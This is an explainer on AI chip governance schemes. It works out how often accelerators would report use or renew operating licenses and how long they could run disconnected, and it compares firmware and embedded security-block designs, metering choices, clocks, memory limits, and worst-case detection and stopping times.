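# How often AI chips would report or renew a license, and how long they could run disconnected

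## What do chips report, what do licenses permit, and when would a chip lock?

Some proposals for governing AI would require chips to check in with an outside body. A chip might have to send a signed report of its use periodically, or it might stop working unless that body renews its license. No government appears to require renewable licenses yet, although Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has said it will require some customers to use a tool that verifies where its products are. Much of what a check-in scheme could achieve depends on how often a chip must make contact and how long it can run without doing so.

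The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One example is Nvidia's H100, a data center chip with 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of the most capable models typically use more than 100,000 H100s. It also explains why regulators look to chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. A few companies dominate the supply chain (Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication, ASML in chipmaking machines). High-end data center AI chips also made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect many others.

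Two policies in particular could use a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in a chip or its firmware that lets an outsider verify or limit how the owner uses the chip. The first is export control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but officials have no dependable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case involving 2,400 chips, in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered through a reseller, installed the chips in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The second policy is international agreements on AI development. A regulator within one country could perhaps rely on cloud providers to report what their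 customers are doing, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that rival states may have nobody they would all trust with so close a view of their AI programs.

### Reporting, licensing, and the two together

A usage report is a signed message from a chip recording what it has done, such as how many operations it has run. Other reports might cover how many chips the owner has wired together, or where the chip is. To check location, servers at known places exchange timed messages with the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from each server. The monitor is the body that receives and judges the reports. It can trust a report without seeing the owner's code or data if the report comes from a "trusted execution environment", a protected region of the processor that the owner cannot tamper with.

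A chip that only reports keeps computing at full speed until a person intervenes, even if a report reveals a violation or no report arrives.

An operating license is a signed message that lets one chip run for a set time or a set amount of work. It is separate from the export license that a seller needs to ship the chip abroad. The literature also calls the arrangement "offline licensing", since the chip can check a license without a live connection. The issuer is the body that signs licenses and can decline to renew them. A license can be broad or narrow in what it permits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licenses for particular actions, such as very large training runs, and licenses without which the device would not work at all.

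Licensing does not by itself tell the issuer what a chip has been doing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple scheme in which the owner of chips with no network link could collect their identity numbers and email them to the regulator, who would send licenses back. Information about the chips' purpose or location is optional on the application form. An issuer that doesn't know what the chips have been doing has to decide on other grounds whether to license them. For instance, if an inspector visited and found some chips missing, the issuer would stop sending licenses for them.

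Several proposals therefore combine reporting with licensing. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, treats "verification" and "operating licenses" as separate tools, but connects them by using the license as enforcement when a chip's user refuses to take part in a legally required verification process. In a combined scheme, the issuer renews the license only if the reports are in order, so a missed report has a consequence even if nobody can find the chip. However, a fault in the reporting channel can also stop a lawful workload.

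### Why permission has to lapse by itself

Requiring a chip to renew its license repeatedly avoids a weakness of remote shutdown, which works only if the regulator's command reaches the chip. Whoever holds the chip controls the building, the power and the network, and can block the command by unplugging a cable or screening the room against radio. A chip that runs until it receives a shutdown command will therefore run for as long as its owner can block that command, and an owner who is breaking the rules has a strong reason to do so.

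Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The chip works only if it has recently received authorization, so an owner who blocked the message would only stop the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further, calling an expiring license "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch, because the owner ultimately decides what information reaches the device.

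The argument seems sound, but it depends on the license actually lapsing. An owner who can forge a license, reuse an old one or freeze the counter can prevent that, whatever the default. The argument also doesn't settle how soon the license should lapse, since even a license good for five years is a dead man's switch.

That last point explains why two papers seem to disagree about what licensing can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a "controllable pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt AI development on chips already in use. The CNAS working paper of December 2024 says offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability", which the paper does not advocate. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the license, because an issuer who decides to stop a chip must wait until the chip has used up the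 permission it already holds. A license that grants an hour's worth of use works almost like an off button, while one that grants a month's worth gives the issuer no quick way to shut the chip down.

How long a chip could keep running also depends on any unused licenses its owner holds. Petrie warned in 2024 that owners could stockpile licenses and keep using them after the issuer had stopped providing new ones. The suggested remedy was for the issuer, before sending more licenses, to require signed evidence from the chip that it had used the earlier ones. This would in effect add a report to the licensing scheme.

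### One chip through a month, and through a week offline

Four lengths of time govern a combined scheme. The values in the table are invented to make the example easy to follow.

| Time | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting interval | From one required report to the next | 7 days |
| Alarm grace | From a missed report until the monitor treats the silence as a warning | 2 days |
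| License allowance | The running time that one license permits | 10 days |
| Lock grace | From the end of the license until the chip locks | 2 days |

Suppose a chip starts work on day 0 with a ten-day license and reports on days 7, 14, 21 and 28. Each time, the monitor finds no problem with the report, and the issuer, which may be the same body, sends a new ten-day license that replaces the old one. The chip never has less than three days left on its license. Software handles the exchange, so the people training a model on the chip have no reason to notice it.

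Suppose a cable fails on day 20 and engineers need a week to repair it. The chip last reported on day 14, so its license is valid until day 24. Its next report is due on day 21 but does not arrive. The alarm grace ends on day 23, and the monitor starts treating the silence as a possible violation; it might call the data center or send an inspector. The license expires on day 24, but the chip keeps working through its lock grace until it locks on day 26. The link comes back on day 27, the chip sends its overdue report, the issuer sends a new license, and work resumes after a one-day stoppage.

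If the same cable had failed on day 15 and come back on day 22, the report would have been one day late and nothing would have happened. An outage's effect depends on when in the cycle it begins and how long it lasts. With these numbers, a week-long outage starting at a random moment has a 2/7 chance of causing no alarm, a 3/7 chance of raising an alarm without locking the chip, and a 2/7 chance of locking it.

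Without licenses, the monitor in this example would still raise its alarm on day 23, but the chip would keep running indefinitely. Without reports, the chip would still lock on day 26, but the issuer would know only that no renewal request had arrived and would have no account of what the chip had been doing.

Many designs count work instead of days. The sample license in Petrie's 2024 design permits 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, a little under six days for a chip running at two billion cycles per second. A chip that counts work could sit idle through a long outage and still have some of its allowance left. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a brief power cut during the outage would lock the chip at once, however many days its license had left. A chip using the 2024 design also loses the unused part of its license when it powers off, but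 it could start again on another license stored in its memory.

### What happens at expiry

A designer has some choice about what happens when a license expires, so a "lock" need not stop the chip completely. The mildest response is to alert the monitor that the license has lapsed while the chip keeps working as before. The license is then little more than another kind of report.

A stronger response is to slow the chip down. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would run only at reduced capacity after their license expires. They add that the restriction could apply to a single capability, such as transfers to memory. A limit on traffic between chips would presumably hurt a training run spread over thousands of them much more than a small job on one. Halving a chip's speed would only delay forbidden work, doubling the time it takes, but at a hundredth of full speed, a month's work would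 take more than eight years.

The strictest response is a halt. In Petrie's 2024 design, a chip without a valid license returns an error message, requests a new license and completes no computation until the issuer sends one. The halt is reversible, but the interruption may harm whatever the chip was working on.

### The reports of January 2024, and what chips can do today

Most of this thinking goes back to two publications from January 2024. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models, and chips with such features might have escaped some restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips* followed on January 8. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, was published by the RAND Corporation, a research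 organization, on January 18. It examined the export control goals that such features could serve, the attacks they might face and the possible defenses. Petrie's designs build on both papers.

Neither Aarne, Fist and Withers nor the RAND scheme settled how often a license should be renewed. In their summary, Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote of a "periodically renewed license key" from the manufacturer or a regulator but did not specify the period. The RAND scheme combines licenses, meters that track use, and throttling when no valid license is present. More than a year later, a paper co-led by O'Gara and RAND's Gabriel Kulp still listed how much each license should allow as an open research question. It noted that smaller limits mean more frequent renewals, which has advantages and drawbacks for governance. In the 2025 paper, Petrie assumes daily and monthly licenses to calculate how much memory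 a chip would need, but does not base those periods on an estimate of how quickly a violation could do harm.

Several of the necessary parts are already on the market. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, checks that its firmware is genuine before it starts, and blocks a return to older versions. It also has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Ansari (2026) cautions in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that their makers intended them for debugging, not for use against an owner who wants to falsify the count. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. This is a precedent for enforcing permission in hardware, but Intel designed it to sell features, not to withstand a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

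No accelerator yet counts its own use in a way the owner cannot corrupt and halts when a license is used up. Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites earlier work that found no working prototypes. Estimates of the time needed depend on how secure the metering must be. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware-only version could reach chips within a year, but acknowledged that it would remain open to physical attack. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware protection. Ansari repeats an estimate that replacing enough of the chips already in service would then take about four more years.

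Reporting is further along. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. A year later, the company said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, a newer class of cloud provider, to use the tool, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The requirement is Nvidia's own, not a statutory one. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips, was still under consideration in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

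## How does a chip measure its allowance and know that it has run out?

The part of a check-in scheme that would stop a chip from working, rather than just locate it, exists only as designs so far. Two papers by James Petrie describe the process step by step. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) examines how much a change to firmware, the low-level code that manages a chip, could achieve on existing hardware. Petrie's 2025 paper proposes building the check into the circuits of future chips. The two designs use different methods to distinguish a new license from an old one, and the method limits how often a chip can renew.

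### The firmware design

In the 2024 design, a license is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it permits, the identity number of the one chip it is for, and a serial number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a processor's circuits. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer holds. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one.

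On powering up, the chip verifies its own firmware, because an owner who could load altered firmware could skip every later step. It then checks its memory for a license. The license must carry the chip's own identity number, a serial number higher than that of any license the chip has used before, a sensible allowance (not a negative number, for example) and a genuine signature. If the license passes, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the permitted cycles to its meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the cycles pass, and at zero the chip halts and checks its memory for another license. If it finds none, it stays halted until a valid one arrives.

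The chip has to record a license as used before running on it. If it recorded this afterwards, a power cut between the two steps would leave a used license looking new. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built and tested a device that follows the same rule for a different purpose. The device sits between an ordinary processor and a small AI accelerator, and it lets a job through only if a separate authority has sealed the job and its sequence number is higher than any accepted before. It marks each approval as used before releasing the job. In tests with a language model, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that were altered or repeated, and it added only about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

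But a reset wipes the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so El-Hadedy has to assume that untrusted software cannot trigger one. That assumption fails in a licensing scheme for accelerators, because the owner controls the power and can restart the chip. The chip must therefore either keep its record of used licenses through a restart or recognize an old license without a record.

### The embedded blocks

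Petrie's 2024 paper already had a fallback for chips with no safe place to keep a record. Each time the chip started, it would put random data into a request and accept only a license that the issuer had signed for that request. The 2025 design makes this the normal procedure and moves it from firmware into thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, spread among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. Each controls a simple function that the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and keeps its own allowance.

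To renew its license, a block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to the issuer. For each nonce, the issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a specified amount to its allowance. The allowance then falls by one with each operation the block authorizes. When it reaches zero, the block stops working, and once enough blocks have stopped, the chip's results are useless.

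An old license fails because it was issued for a nonce that the block no longer uses, so the block doesn't need to store a record of past licenses. The method depends on these random numbers never repeating. Petrie checks this for a million chips with a thousand blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years. That comes to about 3.7 trillion licenses (the paper has 36 trillion, apparently a slip by a factor of ten), and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. The same assumptions imply about two billion signatures a day, or 23,000 a second, a load that would rise in proportion to the renewal rate.

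The designs also keep the issuer's public key in different places. The firmware version stores it in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update. The security blocks have it wired into their circuits, which protects it from accidental changes and tampering but also means it can't be replaced if someone steals the issuer's private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would affect only some of them.

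A chip could still do some work after its allowance runs out. A designer could have it slow down, or fall back on what *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a "baseline ruleset", a short list of uses that nobody can revoke. For example, it might still work in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run programs that the authorities had signed as safe. This baseline would limit the issuer's power over owners. But forcing owners to update it would be difficult, so a loophole in it might last as long as the chip.

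### What the meter counts

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles in the firmware design. Clock cycles are the closest stand-in for time in use, which is simple to regulate. The design doesn't need a finer measure, because the aim is only to switch chips on or off. Every AI chip can count cycles, and a chip probably has several clocks, whose readings it could compare to detect tampering.

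How long the 2024 paper's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts depends on the clock speed:

10<sup>15</sup> cycles ÷ 1.7 billion cycles per second ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

At half that speed, 0.85 billion cycles per second, the same license lasts 13.6 days. An issuer that stops renewing therefore knows how many more cycles the chip can run, but not the date it will stop.

A license that limits clock cycles lasts twice as long on a chip running at half speed, but the chip gets no more cycles. Slowing down therefore doesn't help an owner who wants as much computation as possible. It does matter if an agreement requires all chips to stop by the first of the month, because a cycle limit can't guarantee that. Idle time uses up the license if the clock keeps running while the chip waits for data, but not if the chip stops its clock to save power.

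Cycles are also a poor guide to how much arithmetic a chip has done, because chips work faster on shorter numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives peak rates for the A100, an older Nvidia data center chip. They range from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose cores to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its specialized matrix units. The chip can therefore do up to 32 times as many operations in one format as in another in the same number of cycles.

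Counting operations directly would remove that gap and match the way governments have written rules. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each license allowed 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a developer with 100,000 chips would reach that threshold after using ten licenses per chip, and the issuer could track the total by adding up the licenses. But one license would last an A100 less than two days at its highest rate and about 59 days at its lowest. An issuer that wanted weekly contact could not set a fixed number of operations to achieve it unless it knew in advance what kind of arithmetic the owner would run. It would also have to decide whether an operation on 8-bit integers should count as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

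The allowance could instead be a quantity of energy, which every operation uses and which is hard to hide, but energy use is an imprecise measure of computation. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the energy an operation needs varies with the number format, the values in the calculation, where the chip fetches those values from, and the supply voltage, all of which the operator controls. They studied meters outside the chip, which are harder for the owner to corrupt, and concluded that power measurements alone constrain computation only weakly. In the worst case on A100 hardware, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's full capacity in the number format its operator had declared. An energy allowance would still run out eventually, but the issuer would have little idea how much computation it had permitted.

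O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a longer list of candidates from the RAND working paper, including data moved to and from memory and data sent between chips. These quantities track different kinds of work. Heavy traffic between chips is typical of training or running a model across many of them, so an allowance measured in bytes sent would run out quickly in a large training cluster and slowly on a chip working alone. A regulator concerned only with the largest training runs might prefer this to a limit that treats every chip alike, but it would be much too lenient for a regulator trying to make smuggled chips worthless.

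### What an expiry date requires

For a license to end on a given date, the chip must be able to tell the date reliably. Ordinary computers need outside help to do this. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, describes the usual arrangement. A hardware counter records the cycles since the machine was last switched on, and software converts the count into a time of day using the clock's frequency and a starting time from the network. The frequency drifts with temperature and other factors, so the software has to keep correcting its clock against an outside reference. The owner of a licensed chip may control both the software and the network, so the license issuer can't rely on either.

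According to Nasrullah and Anwar, a sound clock only moves forward, runs at a constant rate, matches the rate of a reference clock, and counts from the same starting date as the reference. A cycle counter only moves forward while the power is on, but its rate changes whenever the chip changes speed, which modern processors do all the time. It also starts counting at power-up rather than from a fixed date.

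A real-time clock is a separate component that keeps actual time whether or not the chip is working. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists one as a requirement for its guarantee processor, a small trusted processor that would check what the accelerator does. O'Gara and colleagues say that such a clock must keep time accurately and resist tampering with its value or rate. They suggest a secure counter that continually corrects itself for temperature and pressure. If its sensors detected something abnormal, the chip might delete the private keys it uses for licensing or identification. The clock also needs a battery inside the protective enclosure so that it keeps running when the chip has no power, including through reboots, shipping and months on a shelf.

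Ordinary clock drift is probably the least of these problems. A clock that is wrong by one part in 10,000 would be about four hours out after five years, which hardly matters if licenses last for days or weeks. Deliberate interference and loss of power matter much more. If the battery dies in a warehouse, the chip loses its record of the date, and the designer has to choose between having it trust the next time it receives and having it treat the failure as tampering. O'Gara and colleagues propose that complete power loss trigger a response similar to that for tampering. An honest owner with a flat battery might then need the manufacturer's help to reactivate the chip.

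A signed message from the issuer can partly replace the clock. If the message includes the date it was signed, the chip can determine that the current date is no earlier than that, but not how much later it is, because the owner may have held the message back.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests it may be possible to add operating licenses to current chips through firmware. Each license would allow a fixed number of operations or amount of clock time and carry an expiration date. Without a clock that the owner can't control, the expiration date would do little, but the limit on operations would still work.

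Where a trusted clock is available, a license could include both a cycle limit and an end date, and expire at whichever came first. Under a license for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and ten days, a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up its cycles after 6.8 days, while one running at half that speed would reach the end date first. The issuer would then know the most work the chip could do and the last day it could do it. The disadvantage for the owner is that a license with an end date also runs down while the chip is idle or under repair.

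### How memory limits the renewal rate

A chip that recognizes old licenses by their serial numbers needs permanent memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and chips have little of it. Petrie proposes making a one-way counter from spare eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore. Chips use the same kind of counter to block older versions of their firmware.

The simplest way to count with fuses is to burn one more for each license, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. A binary count could go far higher in the same space, but fuses can't keep one because a burned fuse can't be reset. Going from 7 to 8, for example, changes 0111 to 1000, so three digits would have to return to zero.

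It is unclear how many fuses are free on existing chips. Petrie guesses "maybe 10s or 100s of unused bits". Over a five-year life, 100 spare fuses would allow one license every 18 days. With only ten, each license would have to last six months. The sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles is too small even for a chip with 100 spare fuses. Running without a break at 1.7 billion cycles per second, the chip would need 268 such licenses in five years and would run out of fuses after about 22 months. Petrie suggests making each license larger and issuing fewer of them. The number of spare fuses would then limit how often the chip could renew, even if the issuer thought a shorter interval was needed for safety.

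Future chips could have more memory. Petrie's 2025 paper includes a version of the security block for designers who don't trust random number generators, whose integrity is hard to verify. This block builds its nonce from its identity number and a count of the licenses it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which start as open circuits and can be permanently connected. Daily licenses for five years would need about 1,826 antifuses per block, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000, so a chip with a thousand of these blocks would need two million. Hourly licenses over the same period would need almost 44,000 per block.

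A third version uses no cryptography, in case a breakthrough lets somebody forge signatures. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer programs 10,000 secret random bits into each block and gives the issuer a copy. To renew, the block picks 50 positions at random and requests the bits stored there. Only the issuer should know them, but the owner relays every answer to the block and can record the bits it contains.

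That is why Petrie gives these blocks monthly licenses. Five years of monthly renewals, with some allowance for restarts, come to roughly 100 licenses, which reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. A new request would then include about 25 bits that the owner had never seen. Guessing them would take around 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, attempts, which would last about a year if the block made the owner wait a second for each. Daily licenses would make the scheme insecure, because after 1,826 requests for 50 random bits each, only about one of the 10,000 bits would still be secret. To be as secure with daily renewals as with monthly ones, a block would need more than 180,000 secret bits.

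| How the chip recognizes an old license | Licenses available in five years | Shortest regular renewal period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 spare fuses | 10 | About six months |
| 100 spare fuses | 100 | About 18 days |
| 2,000 antifuses in each block | 2,000 | One day, with about 170 licenses left for restarts |
| 10,000 secret bits in each block, 50 revealed per license | About 100 | One month, with about 40 licenses left for restarts |
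| A new random number for each request | No limit from memory | As often as the owner can reach the issuer |

Petrie would put several types of block on the same chip, so that breaking one technique would not unlock the chip. The chip would then have several renewal periods. In normal use, the shortest would set how long the chip could run without renewal, because the chip needs all its blocks. If somebody learned to forge the daily licenses, the monthly blocks would still stop the chip, though perhaps a month later.

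### What is lost when the power goes off

Petrie's embedded design explicitly requires the chip to lose its remaining allowance when it powers off. In the firmware design, the chip loses it because secure memory is scarce. Starting from zero is the safe choice because the chip would otherwise have to store the remainder through a restart, and an owner who could alter that record could give the chip any allowance.

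A restarted chip therefore needs a license immediately. The 2024 design accepts a stored license, but the 2025 blocks have to send out new random numbers (nonces) and wait for signed licenses, because nobody could have signed licenses for those numbers before they were generated. The section on costs covers what this would mean for a data center after a power cut.

Restarts use up permanent memory too. With 100 fuses and 18-day licenses, the firmware design has no spare fuses. A chip restarted once a week would burn a fuse each time and run out in less than two years. It would then have to stop permanently or switch to requesting authorization with random data. Blocks without cryptography have about 40 licenses in reserve, enough for eight restarts a year, and Petrie's figures for them assume that owners will not reset the chips often. A restart at a random moment also wastes half a license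 on average, so an issuer that judged a chip's use by the number of licenses it had signed would overestimate that use, perhaps by a lot.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a component that would avoid most of this waste: a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. It could record the total number of operations or cycles the chip has ever run, and a license could set the total at which the chip must stop. After a restart, the count would continue from where it left off, and reloading the same license would not extend the allowance because the limit would be the same.

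The count changes so fast that it is hard to save. Flash memory, the most likely place to keep it, is slow to write and wears out with use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at regular intervals, perhaps once an hour, which comes to about 44,000 writes in five years. A capacitor would store just enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. They also mention rounding the count up at each start. If a chip without the capacitor saved its count hourly and added an hour's worth at every start, an honest owner would lose at most an hour of allowance per restart, compared with nine days on average under an 18-day license that is lost at restart. The owner would gain nothing by timing a power cut.

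A lifetime counter of this sort that the chip's owner couldn't tamper with would remove the strongest technical reason for long licenses, because the chip could renew its license every day without using up its memory and restart without losing its count.

### Stored licenses, repeated licenses and altered meters

An owner who wants to run a chip beyond its allowance can try to save up licenses, reuse one, or make the meter read low. Each tactic has a countermeasure, and some countermeasures also restrict the renewal schedule.

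Saving licenses can be legitimate. Petrie would like chips in the firmware design to hold several, so that work need not stop whenever one runs out. But stored licenses also lengthen the stopping time, which the next section works out. An issuer can limit how many licenses a chip stores by requiring proof of use before sending more. If it never lets a chip hold more than two unused one-week licenses, the chip has at most two weeks of full-speed running in reserve, plus whatever is left on its current license.

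Expiry dates are another remedy, provided the chip has a trusted clock. O'Gara and colleagues note that a real-time clock would stop owners from hoarding licenses and using them later. That holds only if the issuer does not sign licenses too far ahead. If it issued 52 licenses at once, for successive weeks, the owner would still have a year's permission.

Random nonces prevent an owner from collecting licenses in advance, because each license must match a nonce that the block has just generated, but the owner could still build up allowance inside the chip. In the 2025 design every valid license adds to the total, so an issuer that answered ten requests in an afternoon would grant ten licenses' worth of running time. The issuer would have to limit how many licenses it signs, or the designer would have to cap the allowance. Blocks that count licenses in antifuses have a further weakness because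 their nonces are predictable, so an issuer could unknowingly sign licenses for nonces that the block has not yet reached. The obvious safeguard would again be evidence from the chip of how many licenses it has used.

Preventing an owner from using a license twice is the easier problem. The firmware design records the serial numbers of used licenses so that the same chip will not accept one again, and it checks the chip's identity number so that a different chip will not accept it. This works only if the owner can change neither the record nor the identity number. The record therefore has to be permanent. Petrie points out that signing a record in ordinary memory would not be enough, because the owner could restore an earlier version whose signature is still valid. Recording only the highest serial number saves space, but owners must then use their licenses in order, because a chip that has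 accepted number 50 will refuse number 49.

Altered meters are the hardest to deal with, and Petrie concedes that such tampering is "difficult to prevent in general". One defense is to compare several readings. Operation counts, cycle counts and measured power should rise and fall roughly together, so anyone falsifying one would have to falsify the others to match. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* recommends power for this purpose because it is difficult to fake without physically changing the hardware. Energy may therefore be more useful as a check on another meter than as the measure of the allowance.

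A comparison only deters tampering if a mismatch has consequences. Petrie suggests that the chip discard the rest of its current license. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would suffer the same penalty, which grows with the size of the license. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore makes infrequent false alarms one of its design goals. Nobody has run such checks on a large number of accelerators, so it is unknown how infrequent false alarms could be.

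Ansari compares three places to put the meter. The counters already on chips would be the cheapest to adapt, but users can reset them, and Ansari rates them the weakest against a determined owner. A single guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure is easier to protect physically. But it is a single point of failure, and passing all the chip's traffic through it might slow the chip down, though nobody has published by how much. Petrie's blocks are scattered across the chip, so an owner would have to defeat most of them without damaging the logic around them, but they are exposed, with no common enclosure. Ansari favors adapted counters in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and an enclosed processor where more is at stake.

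## How long could a violation run before it is detected or the chips stop?

A check-in scheme leaves some time for cheating even if nobody can forge a license or corrupt a meter. Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation until the monitor has a signal it will act on, and stopping time is the time until the chips can no longer do the work. Both follow from the schedule, so a regulator can calculate them before anyone builds the chips.

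### The longest possible delays

The calculation needs six quantities. The values are again invented, and they assume stricter reporting than the month-long example earlier.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reporting interval | 1 day |
| G<sub>a</sub> | Alarm grace | 2 days |
| A | Assessment time, which the monitor needs to judge a report or a silence | 1 day |
| V | License allowance | 7 days |
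| k | Unused licenses that the chip has in store | 1 |
| G<sub>l</sub> | Lock grace | 2 days |

Suppose an owner keeps reporting but breaks a rule in a way that the reports reveal, for example by running more operations than an agreement allows. The best moment to start is just after a report. The evidence then waits a full reporting interval before it reaches the monitor, who needs some time to judge it:

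detection latency = R + A = 1 + 1 = 2 days

An owner who expects the next report to be incriminating may prefer to send none. The monitor notices nothing until that report is due, waits out the alarm grace, and then has to decide whether the silence is an outage or a violation:

detection latency = R + G<sub>a</sub> + A = 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 days

A silent chip receives no new licenses, but it can use up the ones it has. At worst, it has just started a fresh license and has k more in store:

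stopping time = (1 + k)V + G<sub>l</sub> = 2 × 7 + 2 = 16 days

The reporting interval doesn't appear in this last formula because the chip locks whether or not the monitor has noticed anything. Hourly reports would cut the detection latency for a silent chip from four days to just over three, but the chip would still run for 16 days. Allowing no stored licenses would cut the stopping time to nine days, and one-day licenses with one in store would cut it to four. Petrie suggested in 2024 that regulators choose the number of licenses per chip to spare owners trouble while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency. Storing more licenses is more convenient for owners, but each one adds its whole allowance to the stopping time.

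An owner can do slightly better by reporting and renewing as usual until the issuer refuses. The chip then has a full stock of licenses at the moment of refusal:

stopping time = R + A + (1 + k)V + G<sub>l</sub> = 2 + 16 = 18 days

If the issuer also kept renewing licenses for chips whose reports were late, the detection latency would be four days instead of two and the total would be 20 days. A stricter issuer could sign a license only after the monitor had judged the chip's latest report. The cheater's last license would then depend on the clean report sent just before the violation began, so the issuer would sign that license no later than A after the violation began. That reduces the total to A + (1 + k)V + G<sub>l</sub>, or 17 days. This saves one reporting interval, which is only a day with daily reports but would be a month with monthly ones.

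In the example, the monitor recognizes a silent violation by day 4, but the chips may run until day 16. During those 12 days, only something outside the scheme, such as an inspection or a court order, could stop them. Whether that gap is tolerable depends on how soon the cheater could reach the capability that an agreement forbids. Gan (2026), who models the economics of a pause between two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that this time shrinks during the pause if both sides keep adding chips.

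### What the formulas assume

The formulas assume a license lasts a set number of days. If the license limits clock cycles or operations instead, V is the number of days it would last with the chip running at full speed.

They also assume that one report is enough to reveal the violation. A program can check within seconds whether a chip's operation count exceeds a limit, but some violations are visible only in the combined reports of many chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that an owner could split a large training run into many smaller ones, each below the limit for a single chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that the pieces could run in several data centers or with several cloud providers. The monitor would then have to combine reports from different companies to detect the violation, and A might be weeks instead of a day.

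An owner could also disguise a training run by mixing in irrelevant computation, so that software meant to recognize training sometimes misses it. If each daily report had a 50% chance of exposing the run, the monitor would need five reports to be about 97% sure of catching it. With a day for assessment, that would take six days instead of two, and detection time would have no strict upper limit.

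A full day passes without a missed report only if all the chips report at the same time, so staggering the reports could make detection faster than assumed here. If 100,000 chips spread their daily reports evenly, one is due about every 0.9 seconds, and after six hours of silence 25,000 are overdue. A single missing report is weak evidence of a violation, since chips in large clusters fail fairly often, but the monitor could allow a much shorter grace period when 25,000 are missing. Staggering license renewals would help less, because an owner planning to disconnect could first renew every chip's license, unless the issuer refused early renewals.

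### How much computation fits into the delay

A delay matters because of the work the chips can do in it. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly an H100's peak rate with 16-bit numbers. Assume a utilization of 40%, meaning that a training run achieves 40% of that peak on average:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per day

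At that rate, the cluster needs 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked. If it stopped reporting, it could perform 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the monitor reached a judgment and 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> before the cluster locked, a little more than half the threshold.

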